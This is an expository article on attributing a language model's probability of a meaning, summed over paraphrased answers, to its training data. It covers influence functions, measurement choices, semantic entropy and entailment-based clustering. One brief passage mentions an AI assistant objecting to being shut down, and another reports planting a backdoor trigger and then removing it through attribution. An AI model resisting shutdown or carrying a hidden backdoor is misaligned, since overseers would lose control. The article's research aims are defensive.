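# Attributing the probability of a meaning, summed over a language model's sampled answers, to its training data

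## Training-data attribution and the number it explains

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for tracing a machine-learning model's behaviour back to its training examples. Given a sentence a language model produced, an attribution method scores each training document by how much it contributed to that sentence. Researchers use the scores to debug a misbehaving model, choose data for the next training run, or work out who might deserve credit for an output. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library for attribution and puts the aim in causal terms, as finding the effect of each training item on a behaviour of interest.

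Not every attribution method estimates a causal effect. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, group the methods by the information they use. Some compare gradients of the model's loss, and others compare the model's internal states, the embeddings of a separate model, or the words that two texts share. Methods outside the gradient group assume that a document close to the output in some feature space probably influenced it. Schoenegger and Roth ran twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models and found that rankings from different groups agree poorly. Gradient-based methods estimate what would have happened with different training data, so they need an exact definition of the behaviour to explain.

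### How a language model gives a string a probability

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and it recomputes these probabilities after each token is added. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives the example of "The Sun also", after which most of the probability moves to "rises" because of Hemingway's novel.

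The probability of a longer string is the product of these steps. For a prompt x and a completion y of T tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

If a model is given the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and assigns "George" a probability of 0.6 and then "Washington" 0.95 (invented figures), the string "George Washington" has probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The probability of the full completion includes one more factor, for the special token that ends the text. Because no factor can exceed one, each extra word lowers the probability, and a long way of putting an answer usually has a much lower probability than a short one.

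Products of many small numbers are awkward, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. The training loss on a document is the negative of that sum, so a model has a low loss on text to which it assigns high probability. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the plain sum over tokens, whereas *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) divides it by the length. The division only rescales the result for the string under study, but for training documents it changes how much a long document weighs against a short one.

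The usual procedure for producing an answer samples one token from the first distribution, appends it, samples the next from the new distribution, and continues until it draws the stop token. The probability of sampling a given completion is therefore exactly the product of its tokens' probabilities, provided the sampler doesn't alter the model's distributions (many deployed systems sharpen or truncate them). Ten samples for one question can easily be ten different strings, several of which may mean the same thing.

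### The counterfactual question

Training-data attribution methods aim to predict how a model would have behaved if a given document had been missing from its training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain without the document, but retraining once for every document in a corpus of millions is infeasible. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, ran a small version of the retraining test on training data containing planted falsehoods, such as the claim that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. For each method, it removed the ten highest-ranked documents per entity, retrained the model, and counted how often the model still gave the false answer. Removing the documents picked by attribution methods lowered that rate more than removing those picked by simpler baselines.

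*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives the clearest formal statement of attribution. Every training example i has a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is included as usual and 0 if it is left out. A learning algorithm A, which includes all other details of the training run, such as the learning rate, turns the list of weights w into trained parameters θ. A *measurement function* φ then turns the parameters into a single number. The composition f(w) = φ(A(w)) is therefore the number that training with weights w would produce, and attribution means predicting f(w) for weights that nobody has trained on. In the paper's linear-regression example, A is a weighted least-squares fit and φ is the squared error on one test point.

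The standard prediction is a straight-line approximation around the actual training run, where all weights equal 1:

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1).

The derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ is the influence of example i. Leaving out the example changes its weight by −1, so the predicted change in the measurement is minus its influence. The method assumes that the effect of leaving out fifty examples is the sum of their individual effects, which can fail when documents duplicate or reinforce one another. Training is also random, so two runs on identical data end in different parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initialisation and the data order so that the scores apply to one particular model. Otherwise, a score can at best predict the average over many runs.

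The measurement function must return one real number and be differentiable in the parameters. *Concept Influence* (2026) and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) both impose these conditions at the outset. The second condition rules out some natural choices. To find which training sentences teach a model a point of grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth function of the gap between the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair, one of them grammatical. The more obvious measure was the model's accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence, but a small change in the parameters either leaves accuracy unchanged, so its gradient is zero, or makes it jump, where it has no gradient.

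For language models, the number explained is usually the log-probability of one completion given its prompt, φ(θ) = log p(y | x; θ), as in Grosse and colleagues. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that most earlier work uses the loss on a single query. That loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

### The influence-function formula

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Hampel developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. The derivation is short. Suppose the trained parameters θ* minimise the average training loss J. Give a document z a small extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), with L the loss on that document. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

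∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. Solve for dθ/dε, apply the chain rule to φ, and the influence of z on the measurement is

I_φ(z) = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The loss gradient ∇L(z, θ*) points in the direction in parameter space that makes the model worse at predicting z. More weight on z pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement, which is small in directions where the rest of the training data tightly constrain the parameters and large in directions where the loss is flat. The last factor, ∇φ(θ*), is the *query gradient*, which shows how the measured number changes with a small change in each parameter. The score is large when z moves the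 parameters in directions that strongly affect the measured number.

When φ is a log-probability, a positive score means that more weight on z makes the completion more likely. When φ is a loss, a positive score means that more weight on z makes the completion less likely, so *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) calls a document with a positive score harmful. The predicted effect of adding a copy of z is the score times 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, and the predicted effect of removing z is the score times −1/N.

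For example, training a model with one parameter θ on 100 numbers, with loss ½(θ − x)² on each, puts θ at their mean, say 5. The Hessian is 1. A new training example, 15, has loss gradient 5 − 15 = −10. If the measurement is θ itself, the query gradient is 1, so the influence of the new example is 10 and the predicted change from adding it is 10/100 = 0.1. The true change is 10/101, or about 0.099. If the measurement is θ², the query gradient is 2θ = 10, and the Hessian and loss gradient stay the same. The predicted change is then 1.0, and the true change is about 0.9999.

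A language model's Hessian is too large to invert directly, because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. A model with a billion parameters would have a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the parameter count. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and away from a minimum the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore substitute a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, and add a small multiple of the identity, λI, which guarantees an inverse. They then approximate G with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer of the network separately and builds that layer's part of G from two much smaller matrices, one describing the signals that enter the layer and the other the gradients at its output. Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot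 of computation but happens once per model, and afterwards multiplying any vector by the approximate inverse takes little.

These substitutions have drawbacks. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that EK-FAC's answer is biased and that extra computing time does not improve it. Older iterative solvers converge on the right answer but can take thousands of steps per query. For a network short of its minimum, the formula also no longer approximates full retraining without z. According to Grosse and colleagues, it instead approximates a more local change, in which the loss on z shifts while a penalty keeps the model close to its trained parameters and outputs. On a small fine-tuned model, Quirke and colleagues measured rank correlations with real retraining that ranged from 0.18 to 0.98, depending on the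 method.

### Changing the measurement changes one vector

The measurement function enters the formula only through its gradient, and neither the Hessian nor the training gradients depend on it. Grosse and colleagues organise their computation around this fact. After fitting EK-FAC, they multiply the query gradient by the approximate inverse, then take the dot product of the resulting vector with the loss gradient of every candidate document. Computing those loss gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did, so they process many queries in one pass over the documents, and a new measurement adds one more vector to the batch.

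The same holds outside influence functions in the narrow sense. MAGIC differentiates through the full training run in reverse, starting from the gradient of φ. A new φ requires no redesign, but the backward pass has to run again, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. TrackStar, another scalable method, is a partial exception. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, its stand-in for the Hessian includes the gradients of the queries as well as those of the training data, so new queries also change the curvature estimate.

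Two measurements whose gradients point the same way therefore rank the documents identically. This holds for a string's probability and its log-probability, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, a positive number. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.47 between attributing a token's log-probability and attributing its probability, but it ranks the tokens in a prompt, and the influence formula cannot produce such a gap for training documents. Measurements whose gradients differ in direction can rank the documents differently. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Kowal and colleagues (2026) in which the ordinary loss brought up documents about generic concepts in the query, while a measurement built around the trait under study recovered that trait more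 directly.

### A claim and one of its wordings

If a model says that caciocavallo is Canadian, someone may want to know which training data gave it that idea. The usual measurement scores the exact wording of one answer rather than the idea. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens, including those that set the tone, length and grammar as well as the one that names the country.

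A string's probability can be a poor guide to which facts a model has learned. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examines multiple-choice tests that count the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. In one case, the model missed the correct option when it was worded "charge of -3" but chose it when it was worded "negative three charge". But in one English comparison, paraphrasing turned 102 wrong answers right and 149 right answers wrong.

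Gradients show a similar dependence on form. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss gradients of questions from five benchmarks, each written in seven answer formats. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a noise-corrected cosine similarity near 0.4, while those from the same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a similarity near zero. The study covers only English question answering and fine-tuning examples, so its results may not extend to pretraining documents. Grosse and colleagues, who studied pretraining documents, found that surface overlap matters less as models grow. For an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down, the most influential documents for an 810-million-parameter model shared phrases with the answer, while those for a 52-billion-parameter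 model shared its theme. Even so, a document's influence in their experiments fell to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the reverse order.

All of this can happen even if the formula is correct. A document full of one-word quiz answers may raise the probability of the bare reply "Canada" by teaching the model to be terse. The same document may lower the probability of "It comes from Canada" and "Caciocavallo is a Canadian cheese", leaving the chance that a user gets the false claim roughly unchanged. Its high score is then correct for the string "Canada" but nearly irrelevant to the claim.

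Training-data attribution already makes some allowance for rewording. *DataDignity* (2026) looks for the document behind a model's response and counts variants that preserve the source as correct, but the response is still a single string. The user's question calls for the probability that the model makes the claim in any wording, summed over a whole *meaning class*, the set of completions that say the same thing. That sum is one number and a differentiable function of the parameters, so it qualifies as a measurement function.

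## Defining the probability of a meaning

For a prompt x, the *class probability* P_C of a meaning class C is the sum of the model's probabilities for every string in the class:

P_C = Σ_{s ∈ C} p(s | x).

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used this sum in *Semantic Uncertainty* to separate a model's uncertainty about an answer from its uncertainty about how to phrase it. They treat "means the same as" as an equivalence relation, which means that every string matches itself, if a matches b then b matches a, and if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. This relation divides all possible completions into classes that don't overlap, so the class probabilities add up to one. The definition takes these classes as given, and deciding which strings belong together is a separate problem.

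Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, write the same quantity as a sum over all completions, with an indicator that equals 1 if s is in C and 0 otherwise:

P_C = Σ_s 1{s ∈ C} p(s | x).

The right-hand side is the average value of the indicator over completions sampled from the model. The indicator is either 0 or 1, so this average, P_C, is also the probability that a sampled completion falls in C. The two definitions are equal, but only the second leads to a practical procedure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens, too many to search for the ones that name Paris. Sampling only requires judging whether each sampled string falls in C.

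Both definitions need complete strings. The probability that a completion begins with "Paris" is larger than the probability that it consists of "Paris" and then stops. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) calls the probability of beginning with a string its *prefix probability*. Adding up prefix probabilities can count the same completion twice, because the prefix "Paris" already covers "Paris, of course", so the total can exceed one. Multiplying each prefix probability by the probability that the stop token comes next solves this, since one sample can't be two different complete strings.

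### The capital of France

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with these probabilities, which are invented and follow the pattern of an example by Kuhn and colleagues:

| Completion | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 0.20 | Paris |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.10 | Paris |
| "Lyon" | 0.30 | Lyon |
| all others | 0.15 | neither |

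The most likely string is "Lyon", which is wrong. The most likely meaning is Paris, with P_C = 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55. P_C is the probability that an answer sampled from the model's own distribution means Paris, so a user who gets one sampled answer will probably get the right one. A system that always returned the most likely string would answer "Lyon" every time.

### Surface form competition

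Researchers first noticed this effect in multiple-choice tests that count the most probable option as the model's answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named it in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so much of it goes to "Bathtub", an equally good answer that isn't on the list. They also report that GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

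Their remedy divides each option's probability by its probability after a short generic lead-in such as "the answer is:", so an option scores well if the question makes it much more likely than usual. This corrects for rare wordings without computing a class probability. The method was best or tied for best on 62 to 87 per cent of 16 multiple-choice test sets, depending on the size of the model.

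To check whether competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a cause-and-effect test so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each option instead of the options themselves. Wordings can't compete when there is only one string to score. In the original test, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 as reasons for a bar closing. In the reversed test, the sentence about the bar closing had a log-probability of about −12 after either reason. The effect on accuracy was less clear. Scoring by plain probability improved after the reversal for four of the eight models and got worse for three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original sentences read more naturally, which may have hidden some of the gain.

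Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the competition cannot matter. They would have liked to compare class probabilities directly, but that requires a full list of each option's synonyms. They bound the effect instead. Whatever probability the listed options leave over is the most that all the unlisted synonyms could hold (assuming that no option is a prefix of another, so that the total stays below one). The competition therefore cannot change the prediction if

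1 − Σ_ℓ p(ℓ | x) < p(first | x) − p(second | x),

where the sum runs over the listed options and "first" and "second" are the two most probable. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", it would reach only 0.45.

With "Paris" and "Lyon" as the options in the France example, a probability of 0.45 is left over and "Lyon" leads by only 0.05. The condition fails, and counting the two longer Paris answers reverses the order. A failed condition means only that the order could change. If the longer answers had named Lyon, the order would have stayed the same.

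Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three datasets and found that listing the options in the prompt removes most of the competition. With instruction-tuned models and two worked examples in the prompt, competition could have affected at most 5 per cent of predictions. Reducing competition didn't always improve accuracy. OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model did best with the prompts that put the least probability on the listed options, so competition can't be the main reason for their mistakes. These results help little with attributing free-form answers, which have no list of options to put in the prompt. The condition also concerns only which answer ranks first, whereas attribution needs the value of P_C, which may be far from the probability of any single wording even when competition can't change the top answer.

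*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* instead gives each option several paraphrases and keeps the score of the most probable one. This narrowed the accuracy gaps between models trained on the same content in different languages or wordings by 14 to 96 per cent. The maximum suits that study's question, whether a model knows a fact in some form, but in the France example it still picks Lyon, because the best Paris wording has a probability of only 0.25. It also limits attribution to a single string again, since a small change in the parameters changes the maximum only through the wording that is currently most probable.

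The study's stated objection to a sum or average is that it would test whether a model gives every phrasing a high probability. That is a fair objection to averaging log-probabilities, because one very unlikely paraphrase can sharply lower the average. It doesn't apply to P_C, which is a sum of probabilities, so an unlikely wording adds almost nothing to the total and can't lower it.

### Functions of P_C on one prompt

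A researcher can also measure the logarithm of P_C, which corresponds to the usual log-probability of a string, or its log-odds, log(P_C / (1 − P_C)), which compares the class with everything else the model might say. In the France example, P_C is 0.55, its logarithm is −0.60 and its log-odds are 0.20.

On a single prompt, the choice of scale doesn't affect the order of the documents, just as it doesn't for a single string. Suppose that removing one document would lower P_C to 0.50 and removing another would lower it to 0.53. The logarithms are then −0.69 and −0.63, and the log-odds are 0 and 0.12, so the first removal has the larger effect on all three scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, prove more generally that if one measurement is a strictly increasing function of another, the two give identical exact rankings for any one query. A document's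 exact influence is the measurement after the change to the training data minus the measurement before it. The measurement before the change is the same for every document, so the ranking depends only on the measurement after it, and an increasing function preserves that order.

Randomness in training weakens this guarantee. Li and colleagues define influence as an average over random runs, but their proof assumes that each removal produces a single model. Suppose that removing one document leaves P_C at 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, while removing another always leaves it at 0.48. Removing the first gives a higher average P_C (0.50 against 0.48) but a lower average log P_C (−1.20 against −0.73). The guarantee still holds when the researcher fixes the initialisation and the data order, as Ilyas and Engstrom do.

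Li and colleagues also measured how much rankings differ when the measurements aren't increasing functions of one another. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each of 1,000 test images, they took one gradient step on each of 1,000 candidate training images and recorded the exact change in several measurements. They compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the ordinary loss, −log p for the correct class, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also counted how often two measurements agreed on whether a candidate helped or hurt. They repeated the comparison with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, using 500 test images and 500 candidates.

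| Compared with the loss | FashionMNIST: τ | same sign | CIFAR-10: τ | same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Hard margin | 0.747 | 0.820 | 0.944 | 0.966 |
| Raw score of the correct class | 0.408 | 0.569 | 0.501 | 0.746 |

The soft margin is usually defined as the log-odds, so its perfect agreement follows from the theorem, and only the table's other two rows add new information. The hard margin is the correct class's raw score minus the highest raw score among the other classes, so it ignores the rest. The raw score alone does worst, because a training step that raises every class's score by the same amount raises it without changing any probability. On FashionMNIST, the raw score agrees with the loss about the direction of an effect only 57 per cent of the time, not much better than chance.

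These are image classifiers with ten classes, so the figures don't carry over to sums over strings. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions with written explanations. They had given 500 of the examples a wrong answer and another 500 an unrelated explanation. With measurements of the answer token, the average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) for finding the wrong answers was between 0.64 and 0.94, where random guessing gives about 0.1. With the loss on the explanation, it was only 0.11 to 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding the unrelated explanations, where one gradient method scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer margin.

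They also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer. The best combination of method and measurement was TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over training, with the raw score of the answer token. Retraining without the tenth of the training examples it ranked highest cut the backdoor's success rate from 81 to 5 per cent, about as low as retraining without the planted examples. TracIn found the planted examples much less reliably with the loss on the whole response (average precision 0.481, against 0.872 with the raw score). A measurement for P_C therefore has to isolate the behaviour in question, though no measurement was best on every task.

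### Several prompts at once

People ask about the capital of France in many ways, so someone tracing a belief will usually average the measurement over several prompts. The choice among the three functions then affects the ranking. For a small change in P_C, each function changes by that amount times its slope, which is 1 for P_C, 1/P_C for the logarithm, and 1/(P_C(1 − P_C)) for the log-odds. On a single prompt the slope is a common factor and doesn't affect the ranking, but in an average over prompts it weights each prompt's change in P_C.

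Take three prompts on which the class probability is 0.55, 0.02 and 0.98, and three documents that each affect only one of them (all figures invented):

| Document | P_C on its prompt | Change in P_C | Change in log P_C | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.55 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| F | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.153 |

Each column puts a different document first. Averaging P_C favours D, averaging the logarithm favours E, and averaging the log-odds favours F.

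The average of P_C is the easiest to interpret, since it is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions at random gets the claim. The logarithm gives the most weight to prompts on which the model almost never makes the claim. This suits someone studying how a rare answer emerges, but a single prompt where that probability is near zero can dominate the average. The log-odds also give extra weight to prompts on which the model almost always makes the claim.

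Attribution researchers already use log-odds for classifiers. Wang and colleagues use them for all their classification models except GPT-2, for which they use the training loss, and remark that some measurement functions work better than others in practice. TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method from 2023, also starts from the log-odds. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) explains that the log-odds f are used because the loss can be written as log(1 + exp(−f)), the same form as in logistic regression, so approximations that work there also apply.

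*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a weight can matter. For one token with probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the loss gives very little weight to any token that the model predicts with confidence. In a training document, that can be the token that states the fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents were responsible, and scored the documents with both gradients. In one test, a simple gradient method recovered 1 per cent of the responsible documents with the loss and 35 per cent with the log-odds. Using the log-odds and keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens recovered all of them. They reweighted tokens inside training documents,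 and their questions had one-token answers, so the result doesn't settle which function suits a set of prompts.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues built a fourth candidate from class probabilities, the *semantic entropy*:

SE(x) = −Σ_c P_c log P_c,

where the sum runs over all meaning classes. It is zero when the model always says the same thing in whatever words, and it grows as probability spreads over more meanings. If a model answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over strings is 0.94 and the semantic entropy is 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues use it to predict whether a model's answer is right, and on trivia questions it did so better than entropy over strings. Aichberger and colleagues identify it as the *aleatoric* part of the model's uncertainty, the spread in the model's own distribution, as opposed to doubt about whether training found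 the right parameters.

With semantic entropy as the measurement function, attribution identifies the documents that made the model more or less decided, whatever it decided on. In the France example, with all the other answers counted as one class, semantic entropy is 0.97. Swapping the probabilities of Paris and Lyon leaves it at 0.97, although P_C for Paris falls from 0.55 to 0.30. Because semantic entropy isn't an increasing function of P_C, the theorem about rankings doesn't cover it, even on a single prompt.

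Since the changes in class probabilities must add up to zero, a small change alters the entropy by −Σ_c log P_c · ΔP_c. A document that moves 0.01 of probability from Lyon to Paris lowers the entropy by about 0.006. One that moves 0.01 from the other answers to Lyon lowers it by about 0.007, so an entropy-based ranking puts the document that makes the wrong answer more likely slightly ahead of the one that corrects it. The second document does not change P_C for Paris.

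## Grouping sampled completions by meaning

To estimate P_C, a researcher starts with a handful of sampled answers and no list of classes, so they need a rule for deciding which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues use *bidirectional entailment*, which counts two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" imply each other, so they are equivalent. "Paris is the capital and largest city of France" implies "Paris is the capital of France", but not the reverse, so these two aren't equivalent.

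A short answer such as "Paris" isn't a statement on its own and implies nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it implies that Paris is the capital of France. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of every answer before testing whether answers imply each other.

### The clustering algorithm

Their *equivalence judge*, the model that decides whether two answers match, is a version of the language model DeBERTa-large. It reads two texts and picks one of three labels: the second text follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. It learned to do this from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with human annotations. The algorithm works as follows:

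1. Sample M answers to the question from the language model under study.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own, where it serves as the cluster's representative.
3. Take the next answer and compare it, together with the question, with the representative of an existing cluster. The judge runs twice, once in each direction.
4. If both runs return "entailment", add the answer to that cluster. If not, try the next cluster.
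5. If no cluster accepts the answer, open a new one with this answer as its representative. Repeat from step 3 until no answers are left.

If the samples arrive in the order "Paris", "Lyon", "It's Paris", the first starts a cluster, the second doesn't match "Paris" in meaning and starts another, and the third joins the first cluster.

The number of comparisons depends on how much the answers disagree. When all M answers differ, each one is compared with every earlier one, which makes M(M − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten answers. Each comparison takes two runs of the judge, so ten differing answers need 90 runs. When all ten agree, nine comparisons are enough. With K clusters, the number of comparisons is at most K(K − 1)/2 + K(M − K). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten answers formed 1.9 clusters on average when the model answered correctly and 3.9 when it didn't. Sorting ten answers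 into four clusters takes at most 30 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues say that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model, because the judge is much smaller.

### Order dependence and accuracy

Comparing a new answer with only one member of each cluster is safe if equivalence is transitive, because an answer that matches that member then matches the others too. A trained classifier's judgments aren't guaranteed to be transitive. Kuhn and colleagues concede that their classifier sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent. Without transitivity, there may be no unique way to divide the answers into clusters, and the result can depend on the order of the comparisons.

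Suppose that ten answers to a question about a launch date consist of three "1998", four "October 1998" and three "1 October 1998". Suppose also that the judge matches "October 1998" with both of the others but doesn't match "1998" with "1 October 1998", and that each answer joins the oldest cluster whose first answer it matches. If "October 1998" comes first, all ten answers end up in one cluster. If "1998" comes first, the "October 1998" answers join its cluster, which then holds seven. If "1 October 1998" comes first, they join that cluster instead, and the "1998" cluster holds three. The estimated share of answers meaning "1998" is therefore 1.0, 0.7 or 0.3, depending only on the order of the answers.

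Kuhn and colleagues didn't find this a noticeable problem in practice, because most of the matches they inspected were clear-cut. They labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two datasets, and the judge agreed with their labels 92.7 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and about 95 per cent on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage that the model can read. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate wrongly merged pairs from wrongly split ones, and the two mistakes change a class probability in opposite directions. Accuracy also depends on how many pairs really match. On CoQA, ten answers formed fewer than two clusters on average, so a judge that always replied "same" might have scored fairly well.

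The judge was much less accurate on garbled text. Kuhn and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which gives unlikely tokens more probability than the model itself assigns them. Many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the judge was right on only 61 of 100 hand-checked cases.

### Longer answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, kept the clustering procedure but changed the model that judges entailment. The sampled answers were full sentences averaging 96 characters. They gave a general-purpose language model the question and two answers, and asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second. They compared several such models with DeBERTa and chose GPT-3.5, which agreed well with human raters. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*,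 used DeBERTa for short answers and GPT-3.5 for long ones.

A stronger judge doesn't settle how fine the classes should be. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The clustering put the year and the full date in separate classes, which made the model look uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a failure, since the difference probably doesn't matter for that question, but note that the separation would be correct in other contexts.

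Passages with several claims need a different procedure, because two biographies of the same person may agree on some facts and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, they had a language model write questions that the claim could answer. They used questions rather than regenerating and clustering each sentence, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they clustered those answers together with the original claim. The claim's uncertainty score is the average semantic entropy over its questions.

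Applied to attribution, this method would measure the probability that the model makes a claim when asked about it directly, which can differ a lot from the probability that a biography mentions the claim. To measure the probability of a mention, a researcher could define the class as all passages that state the claim and test only whether the passage entails the claim, not the reverse. Such classes overlap because a single passage states many things, so their probabilities no longer add up to one. This is not a problem for attribution, which needs only the probability of the class under study.

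### Where the judges fail

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used the same kind of clustering to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. When they asked for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details, such as a wrong region or a made-up history. The short answers didn't imply those details, so the entailment test failed and the entropy came out at its maximum, as if the model were guessing. They fixed this by reducing every answer to its final number or last sentence before clustering. This is suitable for studying the claim that Canberra is the capital, but not for studying the invented history, which the reduction discards.

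Pishehvar and colleagues also found that a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer" around the text lowered the judge's entailment scores, even for nearly identical answers, so they turned it off. This finding is in some tension with the method of Kuhn and colleagues, who prepend the question but don't describe adding labels. Pishehvar and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurred.

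Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured several such failures. They built pairs of answers that should or should not match and recorded each judge's average score. The entailment judge's score is the probability of entailment, averaged over both directions. The other judges' score is the cosine similarity between the two answers' *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. The last column shows the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained.

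| Pair of answers | Same answer? | Existing judge | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answer | yes | entailment: 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | yes | entailment: 0.27; sentence embeddings: 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | no | sentence embeddings: 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Correct and wrong answer with the same last four words | no | the model's own internal states: 0.87 | 0.35 |

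The entailment judge's main error is separating answers that agree. In the paper's example, it doesn't match "Charles Darwin" with a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The judge is strictly correct, because the sentence says more than the name. Hoche and colleagues want a judge that checks only whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. Their standard is usually better for attributing a claim.

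Embedding judges make the opposite error, grouping answers that differ in meaning. Replacing Darwin with Alfred Wallace changes little of the sentence, and a general-purpose encoder gives the two versions a similarity score of 0.91. A researcher using it to measure how often a model names Darwin could also count answers that name Wallace.

The table somewhat overstates how well the trained encoder performs, because the test pairs come from the same collection of questions as its training data, though from a different part. Entailment probabilities and cosine similarities are also on different scales, so the scores in a row show the direction of a failure better than its size.

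### Judges built for comparing answers

Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder without anyone labelling pairs of answers as equivalent. They took 3,160 questions with known answers, sampled ten responses to each from Llama-3.1-8B, and had a larger model mark each response as correct or incorrect against the known answer. They assumed that all correct responses to a question mean the same thing and that a correct and an incorrect response never do. Each training example is a triplet of two correct responses and one incorrect response to the same question. The loss is zero once the first correct response is more similar to the second than to the incorrect one by at least 0.2. They never used two incorrect responses as a matching pair, because two answers can be wrong in different ways. Of the 3,160 questions, 1,720 had enough correct and incorrect responses to use.

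When Hoche and colleagues replaced the incorrect responses with negative examples from other questions, the encoder could tell the texts apart by topic and performed much worse.

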